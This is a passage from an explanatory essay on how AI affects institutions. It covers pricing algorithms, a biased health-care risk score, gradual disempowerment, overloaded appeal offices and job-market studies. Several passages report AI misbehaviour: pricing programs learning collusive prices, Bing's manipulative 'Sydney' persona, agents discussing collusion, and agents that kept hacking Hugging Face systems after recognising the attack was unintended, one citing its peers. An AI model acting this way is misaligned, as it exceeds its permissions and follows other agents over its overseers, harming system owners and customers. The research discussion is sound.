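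Calvano and colleagues list further doubts about their results. Real rivals may use different kinds of program. A firm may also cut its price because its costs fell, and a competitor can't easily tell this from an attempt to undercut. When a second seller entered and left their simulated market at random, Δ fell below 60%.

Pricing programs can also push prices down. Fisher (2025), in an article for the American Antitrust Institute, mentions evidence that landlords who use them match rents more closely to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. Fisher also cites theoretical models in which better forecasts undermine a cartel, because a member who expects high demand has more to gain from secretly undercutting the others.

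The objection about speed does not apply to language models, which reached high prices within a few hundred periods. But they have not been setting real prices long enough to produce much public evidence. Keppo and colleagues note Delta Air Lines' announcement that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. No study as good as the petrol-station research exists yet for any market where language models set the prices.

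## When does explaining a model's output require facts about society?

So far, borrowers, voters and rival sellers have mattered because of what happens after a model produces an output. Smart and Kasirzadeh instead use social facts in their socio-structural explanations to explain why the model produced that output.

Their argument concerns uses such as hiring and health care, where they think the most important constraints on a model's behaviour may lie outside the model. They don't claim that every output needs an explanation that includes facts about society. If a model labels a photograph "dog", pointing to the pixels around the ears and tail may be enough.

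### What counts as a social structure

Smart and Kasirzadeh take their definition of a social structure from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. A social structure combines institutional rules, routines of interaction, the resources people can mobilise, and physical things such as buildings and roads. It is fairly stable and opens some options to people while closing others. The grading curve that allowed only one A is a small example. Haslanger's larger example concerns why women remain economically worse off than men. A structural explanation is based on the workplace practices, norms and power relations that shape which choices women have, rather than on biology or women's own preference for raising children over high-paying careers.

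Smart and Kasirzadeh describe a hypothetical model that keeps recommending men for senior jobs. It deducts 0.1 points for each year of a long career gap. Of the women, 40% have such gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps average one year. The deduction averages 0.10 points across all the women and 0.01 across all the men. Anyone who read the model would find the deduction, but they would need to know who usually looks after children to explain why, on average, it lowers women's scores ten times as much as men's.

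*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "structural" in this field. Researchers who model causes use the word for the pattern of arrows between variables, while theorists of justice use it for how policies, laws and norms organise society. Smart and Kasirzadeh use it in the second sense.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

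Their main case is a real one from American health care, where many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Government Technology identifies the product as Impact Pro, from the insurance and health-services company UnitedHealth Group.

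The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm computed a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

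Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

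This happened because the algorithm's developers had trained it to forecast a patient's total medical costs, and hospitals used the forecast as a measure of need. The forecast was about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients, so an accurate forecast of cost was a biased measure of need. Overall averages would have hidden this, because Black patients were sicker and therefore cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540).

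Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the target by training three new models in the same way, again without race, and looking at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
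| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of patients who were Black. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

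Optum, the UnitedHealth division that sells the product, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that doctors' expertise matters more than the score, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The hospital's records give this argument little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

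### What a perfect reading would leave out

If this algorithm were fully interpretable, we would know how much each diagnosis, prescription and dollar of past spending added to a patient's score. Smart and Kasirzadeh expect that past cost would stand out as an important input. We would also know that race was not an input and that two patients with identical claims always got identical scores, which would sound reassuring.

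We would not know why equally ill patients had different claims. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons from earlier research. Poverty can keep even insured people from seeing a doctor, for example because they lack transport or can't leave a job or a child. Race can also matter directly, through discrimination, patients' distrust of the health system, or doctors' beliefs about Black patients' tolerance of pain. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

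Whether explaining a model's output requires facts about society depends on the question. The model and a patient's claims fully explain why that patient scored at the 60th percentile. But asking why Black patients score lower than equally ill White patients compares the scores with need, which the model never measured directly, so the answer has to include how illness led to claims. If equal illness had led to equal care and equal claims, the same parameters would not have produced the gap. Smart and Kasirzadeh are right that answering this kind of question requires facts about society.

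Their own explanation is vaguer than it could be, though. They attribute the bias to a health-care system with "longstanding racial inequities", which on its own is close to the kind of label Ylikoski warned against. It explains the bias only when someone adds that worse access to care leads to fewer claims, and that fewer claims lead to a lower forecast. Most of the evidence for those steps comes from Obermeyer and colleagues.

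### Was the target the whole problem?

One could object that nobody needed a theory of society, because the fault lay in the choice of target, which the developer had disclosed. UnitedHealth said that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit modelled on this case, in which an analyst learns the target by reading the developer's promotional materials. The manufacturer's trial repair changed only the target in the model's design.

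This objection is right about which design decision had to change. But predicting cost is a fault only if cost is a worse guide to need for some people than for others, and the design documents don't show whether it is. The target was publicly known, since the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The industry kept using cost even though researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

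A new target raises the same issue. Milliman, which sells competing risk scores, notes that poorer patients may struggle to get care at all, in which case their conditions never appear in the claims. A model that predicts recorded illness could then underestimate their need too. The true gap might even be larger than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions if Black patients' illnesses were more likely to go undiagnosed.

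Developers could also have changed the model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital's data and kept cost as the target, but removed past costs and demographic details from the inputs. However many places the programme had, the simpler model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year than the full model did, and it enrolled more Black patients. Removing inputs usually makes a forecast of cost less accurate, but here it made the forecast a better guide to need. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues more generally that giving up some of a model's measured accuracy can make the decisions based on it both more accurate and fairer.

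Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that including an input can worsen predictions of the outcome that matters if, among otherwise similar people, the input is associated with more of the proxy but less of that outcome. For example, if two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again. But if the neighbourhoods have similar amounts of crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Including the neighbourhood would therefore improve a forecast of arrests and worsen a forecast of crime. A developer can't determine from arrest records alone whether this is happening, and so has to make assumptions about how the police work. These are assumptions about society, although they are much more modest than a general theory of social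 structure.

### Could an auditor do without social theory?

An auditor can find out whether a score is biased, by how much, and which of the available targets would be better without explaining why Black patients receive less care. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias by comparing the scores with health records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a statistical tool called AEquity that can do part of this work. It could pick out the least biased target in this case from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

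But the auditor first has to choose the right comparison. An auditor who compared the scores with later costs would have approved the algorithm, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that it would also have passed a conventional test of validity. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others that researchers test for. According to the playbook, a person has to state what the algorithm should predict, because no basic check will reveal that the target is wrong. The auditor also has to decide which groups to compare, and one who chooses race probably does so because they already know something about American health care.

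The audit also doesn't establish why equal need led to unequal cost. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 commentary in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out that many causal models can produce the same data. Choosing between them takes experiments and expert knowledge, including from the social sciences. The choice matters for any remedy outside the software. A better target would give more Black patients a place in the programme, but it wouldn't remove the barriers facing patients left out of it. Offering lifts to the clinic could help if the main barrier is transport but would probably do little if it is distrust, and the gap between scores and illness could look the same in both cases.

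### When outputs become new data

Saying that society helps explain a model's outputs is different from saying that the outputs change society. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a related distinction that Friedman and Nissenbaum drew in 1996, between "preexisting" bias, which comes from social institutions and practices, and "emergent" bias, which arises when people use a system. The health-care algorithm is a clear case of preexisting bias. If the hospital had never read the scores, unequal access to care would still have explained the gap, but the scores would have changed nothing. Conversely, the Q-learning programs learned high prices in a simulated market with no social history, and they could still cost real customers money if shops used them.

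Most of Obermeyer and colleagues' evidence is about what caused the scores. They showed who got high scores and who enrolled, but not how much sicker anyone became because they didn't get a place in the program.

The two claims are connected when a model's outputs affect the data that a later model learns from. An enrolled patient gets extra appointments, which generate insurance claims that feed into the next year's score. A patient who narrowly missed the threshold has no such claims. Smart and Kasirzadeh describe a cycle in which the algorithm perpetuates inadequate care. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026), which draws on fieldwork with a prediction tool in preventive care, uses a sociological idea that fits this cycle. The idea, called the "duality of structure", is that people act within social structures and also reproduce them by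 acting.

In this hospital, however, even the direction of the loop is uncertain. Such programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, but they also aim to prevent expensive emergencies. An enrolled patient's score next year will tend to rise or fall with their total costs, so higher costs would keep current patients in the programme, while lower costs would open up places for others. The loop may also be weak, since enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the records. To find out, researchers would have to compare the later claims of patients who enrolled with those of similar patients who did not.

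## Could AI systems that are each understood and well behaved still damage institutions?

The health-care algorithm had an identifiable fault, since it predicted cost when the hospital wanted to know about need. Some researchers argue that AI could seriously damage institutions even if no model had a fault. They call a well-behaved system "aligned", which roughly means that it does what people want. Most of them write about behaviour, not interpretability, but a main use of full interpretability would be to confirm that a model behaves well. That confirmation would be less reassuring if well-behaved models can still do harm.

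### Governments and markets that no longer need people

Economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest that an even more important reason may be that these systems need people to run. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, much of that reason disappears. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone.

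In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to paying for labour for over a century, and most people can buy things because they can sell their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into handing tasks, and then decisions, to AI, because firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. If AI raises output to 500 and the wage share falls to 20%, workers earn 100. They are better off, but they have much less influence over what the economy produces. If the wage share falls to 5%, they earn only 25, even though the economy is five times as rich. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "relative disempowerment", and use "absolute disempowerment" for the extreme case in which people struggle to meet basic needs. In their simplified model, wages rise for a while before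 they collapse, so rising wages would not prove that workers will keep benefiting.

Someone who inspected the purchasing agent at one of these firms would find it comparing suppliers on price and quality, as its owner asked. If it chose a supplier with no human staff, it did so because that supplier was cheaper. They could also learn which tasks the model can do, which would help estimate how much human work it might replace. But the wage share depends on the decisions of thousands of firms, and what workers have to live on also depends on taxes and on who owns the machines.

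The cultural step treats ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person. A custom that ruined the community practising it tended to die out with it, which limited the harm. That limit weakens once AI systems also write, recommend and pass on material. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

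The harm was minor, and interpretability might work fairly well here, because an inspector could presumably find whatever a later model had learned about Sydney. But nobody could have learned by inspecting Bing's model that people would find Sydney worth sharing. AI companions are a harder case. If a model is patient and kind in every conversation, and some of its users gradually stop seeing their friends, someone inspecting the model will find only the patience and kindness.

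Kulveit and colleagues draw on history for the political step. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend rights. "Rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might likewise depend less on its citizens and ignore them more easily. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do to the population they come from.

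An inspector could easily misjudge an automated police force. Perfect obedience would look like success to whoever commissioned the force, but the safeguard was that human police might disobey. Inspection could show whether the system would refuse an order to fire on protesters, which would be well worth knowing, but not whether the government would keep using a system that refused.

Repairing one institution can put more strain on another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it replaces their income, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

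This argument is a chain of plausible steps, not a forecast from data. It depends on AI replacing people in nearly every kind of work, and the rentier states, the best real-world evidence for it, differ from other countries in more ways than their source of revenue. Kulveit and colleagues want to track the problem with statistics that can be collected without examining a model's internals, such as AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws.

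### An office swamped by legitimate requests

A second argument needs much weaker assumptions. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) assumes that every model is aligned and that AI only helps people with their work. It points out that appealing a decision or requesting a record takes time, and that many public offices rely on this to keep the number of requests within what their staff can read. After the 2020 election, activists flooded American election offices with public records requests without using language models, and places such as Maricopa County had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

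Consider an office that hears appeals about housing benefit. Its four caseworkers can each decide 300 appeals a year. Every year 10,000 people receive a decision that they have good grounds to challenge, and then a writing tool arrives. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write an appeal | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Share of the 10,000 who appeal | 10% | 30% |
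| Appeals per year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Appeals the office can decide per year | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Backlog after one year | None | 1,800 |
| Backlog after two years | None | 3,600 |

Somebody who appeals at the end of the second year will wait three years for an answer. Nobody in the example lied or filed twice, and the tool wrote accurate appeals. An engineer who fully understood the tool's model could certify that it would always do so. To foresee the backlog, the engineer would have needed to know how many people had grounds for an appeal, how many of them had been put off by the paperwork, and how fast the caseworkers worked.

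The cover letters on Freelancer.com also became easy to write, but the damage there was that employers learned less from each one. In the benefit office, each appeal can be as informative as before, but there are too many of them.

The office could try to filter the appeals. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a strict filter rejects real citizens, a lax one lets the flood through, and any bias in the filter affects who gets heard. In this example, cutting 3,000 appeals to 1,200 would mean turning away 1,800 people with good cases. A fee or a more complicated form would make appealing harder again, which would hurt people with little money or help. The office could also give its caseworkers AI tools, but each caseworker would have to decide 750 appeals a year instead of 300 to keep up.

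The argument somewhat understates the harm friction does. Before the tool, 9,000 people with good grounds never appealed, probably including many for whom six hours of paperwork was hardest. The office coped because most people gave up. Three-year waits are real damage, but the tool also made an existing failure visible. Maricopa County is evidence that such offices are fragile, but it doesn't show that AI has already overwhelmed one.

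Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also worry about many people consulting the same few models. They cite Condorcet's theorem about groups that vote on a question with a right answer. If 101 jurors each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 follow one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. They acknowledge that real voters were never independent, because people share news and evidence. They also describe an opposite danger, in which models flatter each user and harden existing differences. They say it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, because that depends on how personalised the assistants become, how firmly people hold their views and what is profitable.

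Full interpretability would ease another of their concerns. When an office denies somebody a benefit on a model's advice, nobody can currently confirm that the reasons the model gives are the ones that produced the advice, but an auditor with full interpretability could. People still could not review every decision, because an AI system may make millions where a caseworker makes hundreds. Trade secrets and contracts can also keep auditors from examining a model even when the tools to do so exist.

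### Well-behaved agents in groups

Companies increasingly let AI agents work with one another. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment does not carry over from single systems to groups of them, or from groups of AI agents to a society that includes people, and cites four recent experiments with groups of agents. The pricing programs that learned not to undercut each other are a similar case.

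De Marzo and colleagues studied how opinions spread among agents, counting an agent as aligned if it stuck to its default position. They found that pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite position. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of several agents, using models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse when judged by the principles.

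Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let some of them talk privately. This could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, which made the group perform worse. Agents that discussed colluding did not always collude, however. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted could substantially change what the group decided.

Großmann acknowledges that the four experiments use different definitions of alignment and that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments show that safety training or a shared goal doesn't guarantee good group behaviour, but not that perfectly aligned agents can behave badly as a group. They also provide little evidence about the limits of full interpretability. Someone who completely understood every agent, and knew who would speak to whom and in what order, could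 in principle calculate what the group would do, just as one can work out prices from two finished pricing tables. This calculation is no longer possible once the group includes people.

Großmann gives an example that does include people: a small hacking group that can attack familiar systems but meets a target running unfamiliar software. An aligned model explains the software's architecture, interprets some logs and helps adapt existing code, all of which it should do for an ordinary programmer. Suppose the attack has three steps and the group has a 50% chance of completing each, so the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the model's help raises each chance to 80%, a fairly modest improvement, the attack succeeds 51% of the time, about four times as often.

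Whether a model that helps hackers counts as aligned depends partly on how the word is defined. Großmann wants to judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, because otherwise people can call any bad outcome misalignment after the event. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did great harm, a definition based on consequences would make that system misaligned in retrospect. One can choose a definition under which aligned systems never do harm, but then nobody could tell whether a model was aligned without also knowing what would happen in the world.

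### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related point in their newsletter in 2024. *AI safety is not a model property* uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model that writes the email has no access to.

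If a marketer and a fraudster type the same request x, the model computes the same f_θ(x) for both, so even fully understanding its internals would not help anyone tell them apart. The model could avoid helping the fraudster only by refusing the marketer too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming email. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of requests a customer has made, which are much better evidence of the customer's purpose than any single request.

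In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Deciding where a measure belongs takes skill, and O'Keefe finds blanket statements that rule out either kind unhelpful.

O'Keefe and the pair Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mostly about emphasis. Despite their sweeping title, Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children whatever the context, and they don't consider it useless to test or align models. They originally listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception. After a reader objected, they agreed that a model can't know whether the person in the picture consented, so this case fits their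 rule. They still think it reasonable for developers to make a model refuse all nude images, because refusing has few downsides. This strongly supports O'Keefe's position, since developers would be intervening at the level of the model in a case where safety isn't a property of the model.

Recent events have strengthened O'Keefe's side. The phishing example depends on the harm being hidden from the model, but much of the harm is visible to an agent that carries out an attack itself. Großmann mentions an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack, but they continued. One of them explained that its peers were doing it. The defect was at least partly in the models, and better tools for looking inside them might have caught it,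 though the remark about peers suggests that the group also mattered.

### Would people let it happen?

The most direct criticism of gradual disempowerment comes from Jedlička, who objects that the scenario includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. In the example of the lender's three towns, Kulveit and colleagues describe only towns where ε is positive. Jedlička expects negative feedback too, because people notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

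Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while the Chinese government tightly controls both the technology and public debate about it. A prediction of disempowerment could also help prevent disempowerment, if it frightened people into stopping AI development before the predicted point.

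Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and they think governments equipped with AI might be able to stop unrest before it became a threat. The dispute is partly about how much attention resistance deserves, and partly a factual one about whether people will resist while they still have something to withhold. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. The writers who went on strike in 2023 had that leverage, but it is unknown whether workers will still have it in a largely automated economy. Studying the models that replace them would answer only part of that question.

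Jedlička's account isn't very comforting either. The machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and a failed revolt can strengthen its target. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before an uprising interrupted it, and thinks luck may partly explain how often societies have escaped such traps. Jedlička describes conflict instead of a smooth decline, and conflict can also damage institutions.

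Corrective feedback also depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that AI can make this harder. People trust a tool that usually works sooner than they should, and its serious failures may be too rare to correct that trust. An office may keep a human reviewer who no longer has the time or authority to overrule the software. The paper presents this argument as a way of organising existing research and does not estimate how often these problems occur.

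Narayanan and Kapoor question the speed of this process. Their best-known essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative but argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits its effects more than progress in the models does. They regard alignment as one defence among many and resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, as the most neglected.

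Kapoor and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues, and Großmann all consider alignment useful but not enough, and differ only in emphasis. The disagreement about speed is factual. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace any firm or government that is slow to hand decisions to AI, while Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to remain the bottleneck. Records of how quickly firms delegate decisions, and of what happens to those that don't, would help settle this, as would evidence on jobs.

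Slow change would help in some cases and harm in others, though. If firms take decades to hand over their decisions, people have that long to protect their influence, but if a benefit office takes decades to adapt to a writing tool that its applicants adopt in a year, its queue keeps growing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that institutions eventually adjusted to the printing press and the internet, but they fear that institutions will have only years to adjust to AI, rather than decades. Großmann agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people and institutions stand between AI and its effects, and adds that institutions also change in response to AI, sometimes in harmful ways. For example, an office could adapt quickly to a flood of appeals by abolishing the right to appeal.

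## How are the effects of AI on people and economies measured?

Economists have begun to measure whether AI displaces workers, and how quickly. Nobody can observe the same economy without AI, so they need a substitute for that comparison. They can withhold AI from some people at random, compare people who adopted it early with people who adopted it late or not at all, or study records of what people do with it. None of these methods involves looking inside a model, and each rests on an assumption that can fail.

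### What an experiment assumes

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who gets the AI tool. If the groups are large, people with and without the tool will be similar in talent, ambition and other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the tool. The experiment that moved X users between feeds was randomised, as was much of the research on productivity. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts the productivity gains from AI at 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, where people do their normal work.

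We can't tell from these gains what happens to jobs. If AI lets each accountant do 25% more work, a firm needs a fifth fewer accountants for the same amount, but lower prices might bring in enough new clients to keep all of them busy.

Randomisation also doesn't protect against spillovers. The comparison assumes that giving AI to one person or firm leaves the others unaffected. Suppose that 100 firms each employ ten junior analysts, and researchers give an AI system to 50 of the firms at random. A year later, every firm with AI employs eight. The measured effect depends on how many analysts the other 50 firms employ by then.

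| Response of the firms without AI | Juniors at each firm with AI | Juniors at each firm without AI | Job losses the experiment implies | Actual job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 8 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| They hire the juniors whom the other firms let go | 8 | 12 | 200 | 0 |
| They stop replacing juniors because they expect to buy AI soon | 8 | 8 | 0 | 200 |

The experiment's estimate is the gap between the two kinds of firm, multiplied by the 50 firms that got AI. If the juniors move from firms with AI to firms without it, the gap is four per firm and the estimate is 200 lost jobs, although all 1,000 juniors still have one. If the firms without AI freeze hiring, there is no gap and the estimate is zero, although 200 jobs have gone. A larger sample of firms would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct them. Researchers can randomise whole towns instead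 of single firms, which keeps more of the spillovers inside each group, but they then have far fewer towns to compare than they had firms.

Nobody has randomly assigned AI to a national labour market, so the main evidence on jobs comes from other methods.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The most discussed evidence comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a study they first published in August 2025. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. Because the records don't show who uses AI, they ranked occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

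OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between then and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would now employ 110 young workers for every 100 they had at the start, but they employ 89. That is a shortfall of 19%. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. (The earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so the rise from 13% to 19% overstates the change.)

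Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job loss. The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which makes the change easy to miss.

Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Attributing this gap to AI requires assuming that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown like the rest. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and could have hurt some occupations more than others, but adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates only reduces the gap to 17.8 points.

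The pandemic matters more because it raised the employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and part of the later decline only reversed that gain. The reversal was complete by November 2022, but relative employment then fell by about another 17 points.

Education is the most serious complication. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference halved to about 9 points, which is statistically significant only by a lenient test. Whether this adjustment is right depends on why education matters, which the payroll data don't show. The adjustment removes a distortion if the pandemic left recent graduates badly prepared, but it removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure if language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

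The firms in the ADP sample are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, where it could easily be due to chance. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services but different results for education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, and warn against applying the size of the gap to the whole economy.

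### Adopters and non-adopters in Denmark

Researchers who know which people and firms use AI can ask a sharper question. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Denmark's statistical office to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The researchers then linked the answers to official records of everyone's pay and hours. Their method, called difference-in-differences, is a subtraction:

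effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, users earned about 9% more than similar people who didn't use chatbots, and in workplaces that didn't encourage it, they earned about 4% more. These gaps existed before ChatGPT came out, so figures for 2024 alone could have made it look as if chatbots had raised pay. After subtracting the earlier gaps, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), gave a tighter limit of 1%.

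The method assumes that adopters and non-adopters would have changed in the same way if chatbots had never arrived. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two groups were changing in similar ways beforehand. In Denmark, adopters' pay was already growing slightly faster, and the 2% limit allows for that.

Jobs did change in other ways. Among chatbot users, 85% said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as reviewing what the chatbot wrote. Users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation. The pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

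Early-career employment fell in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, as it did in America, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard use this result to limit how much adoption could have contributed to the decline. Young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the data rule out that encouragement lowered the share at those workplaces by more than a third of a percentage point. Adoption therefore explains at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, which is under a quarter of the decline.

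This limit holds only if AI did not also change hiring at the other workplaces. If employers stopped recruiting juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, the decline would appear everywhere, as it does in the last row of the table of 100 firms. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such hiring freezes may have caused the decline.

They give several reasons to think that spillovers are small. For example, the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in the economy, and 99.5% of people who didn't use chatbots said chatbots had not affected their pay. This is good evidence about people who have jobs, but everyone in the survey worked in one of the 11 occupations, so it could not include a graduate whom nobody had hired. The survey did find some spillovers in the content of work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had new tasks because of chatbots,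 mostly dealing with pupils who used them.

### Why careful studies disagree

The American and Danish studies both found fewer young people in exposed occupations, so they conflict less than their reputations suggest. The American study compares occupations, while the Danish one compares employers within an occupation. Anything that affects every employer in an occupation, such as the expectation of AI or a weak market for that kind of work, therefore appears in the American comparison but cancels out in the Danish one. The Danish records also end in December 2024, eighteen months before the American ones, and the gap in the American data grew during those months.

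Research from autumn 2026 is consistent with this. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since the end of 2022, but that firms that use AI intensively have no fewer employees overall than other firms.

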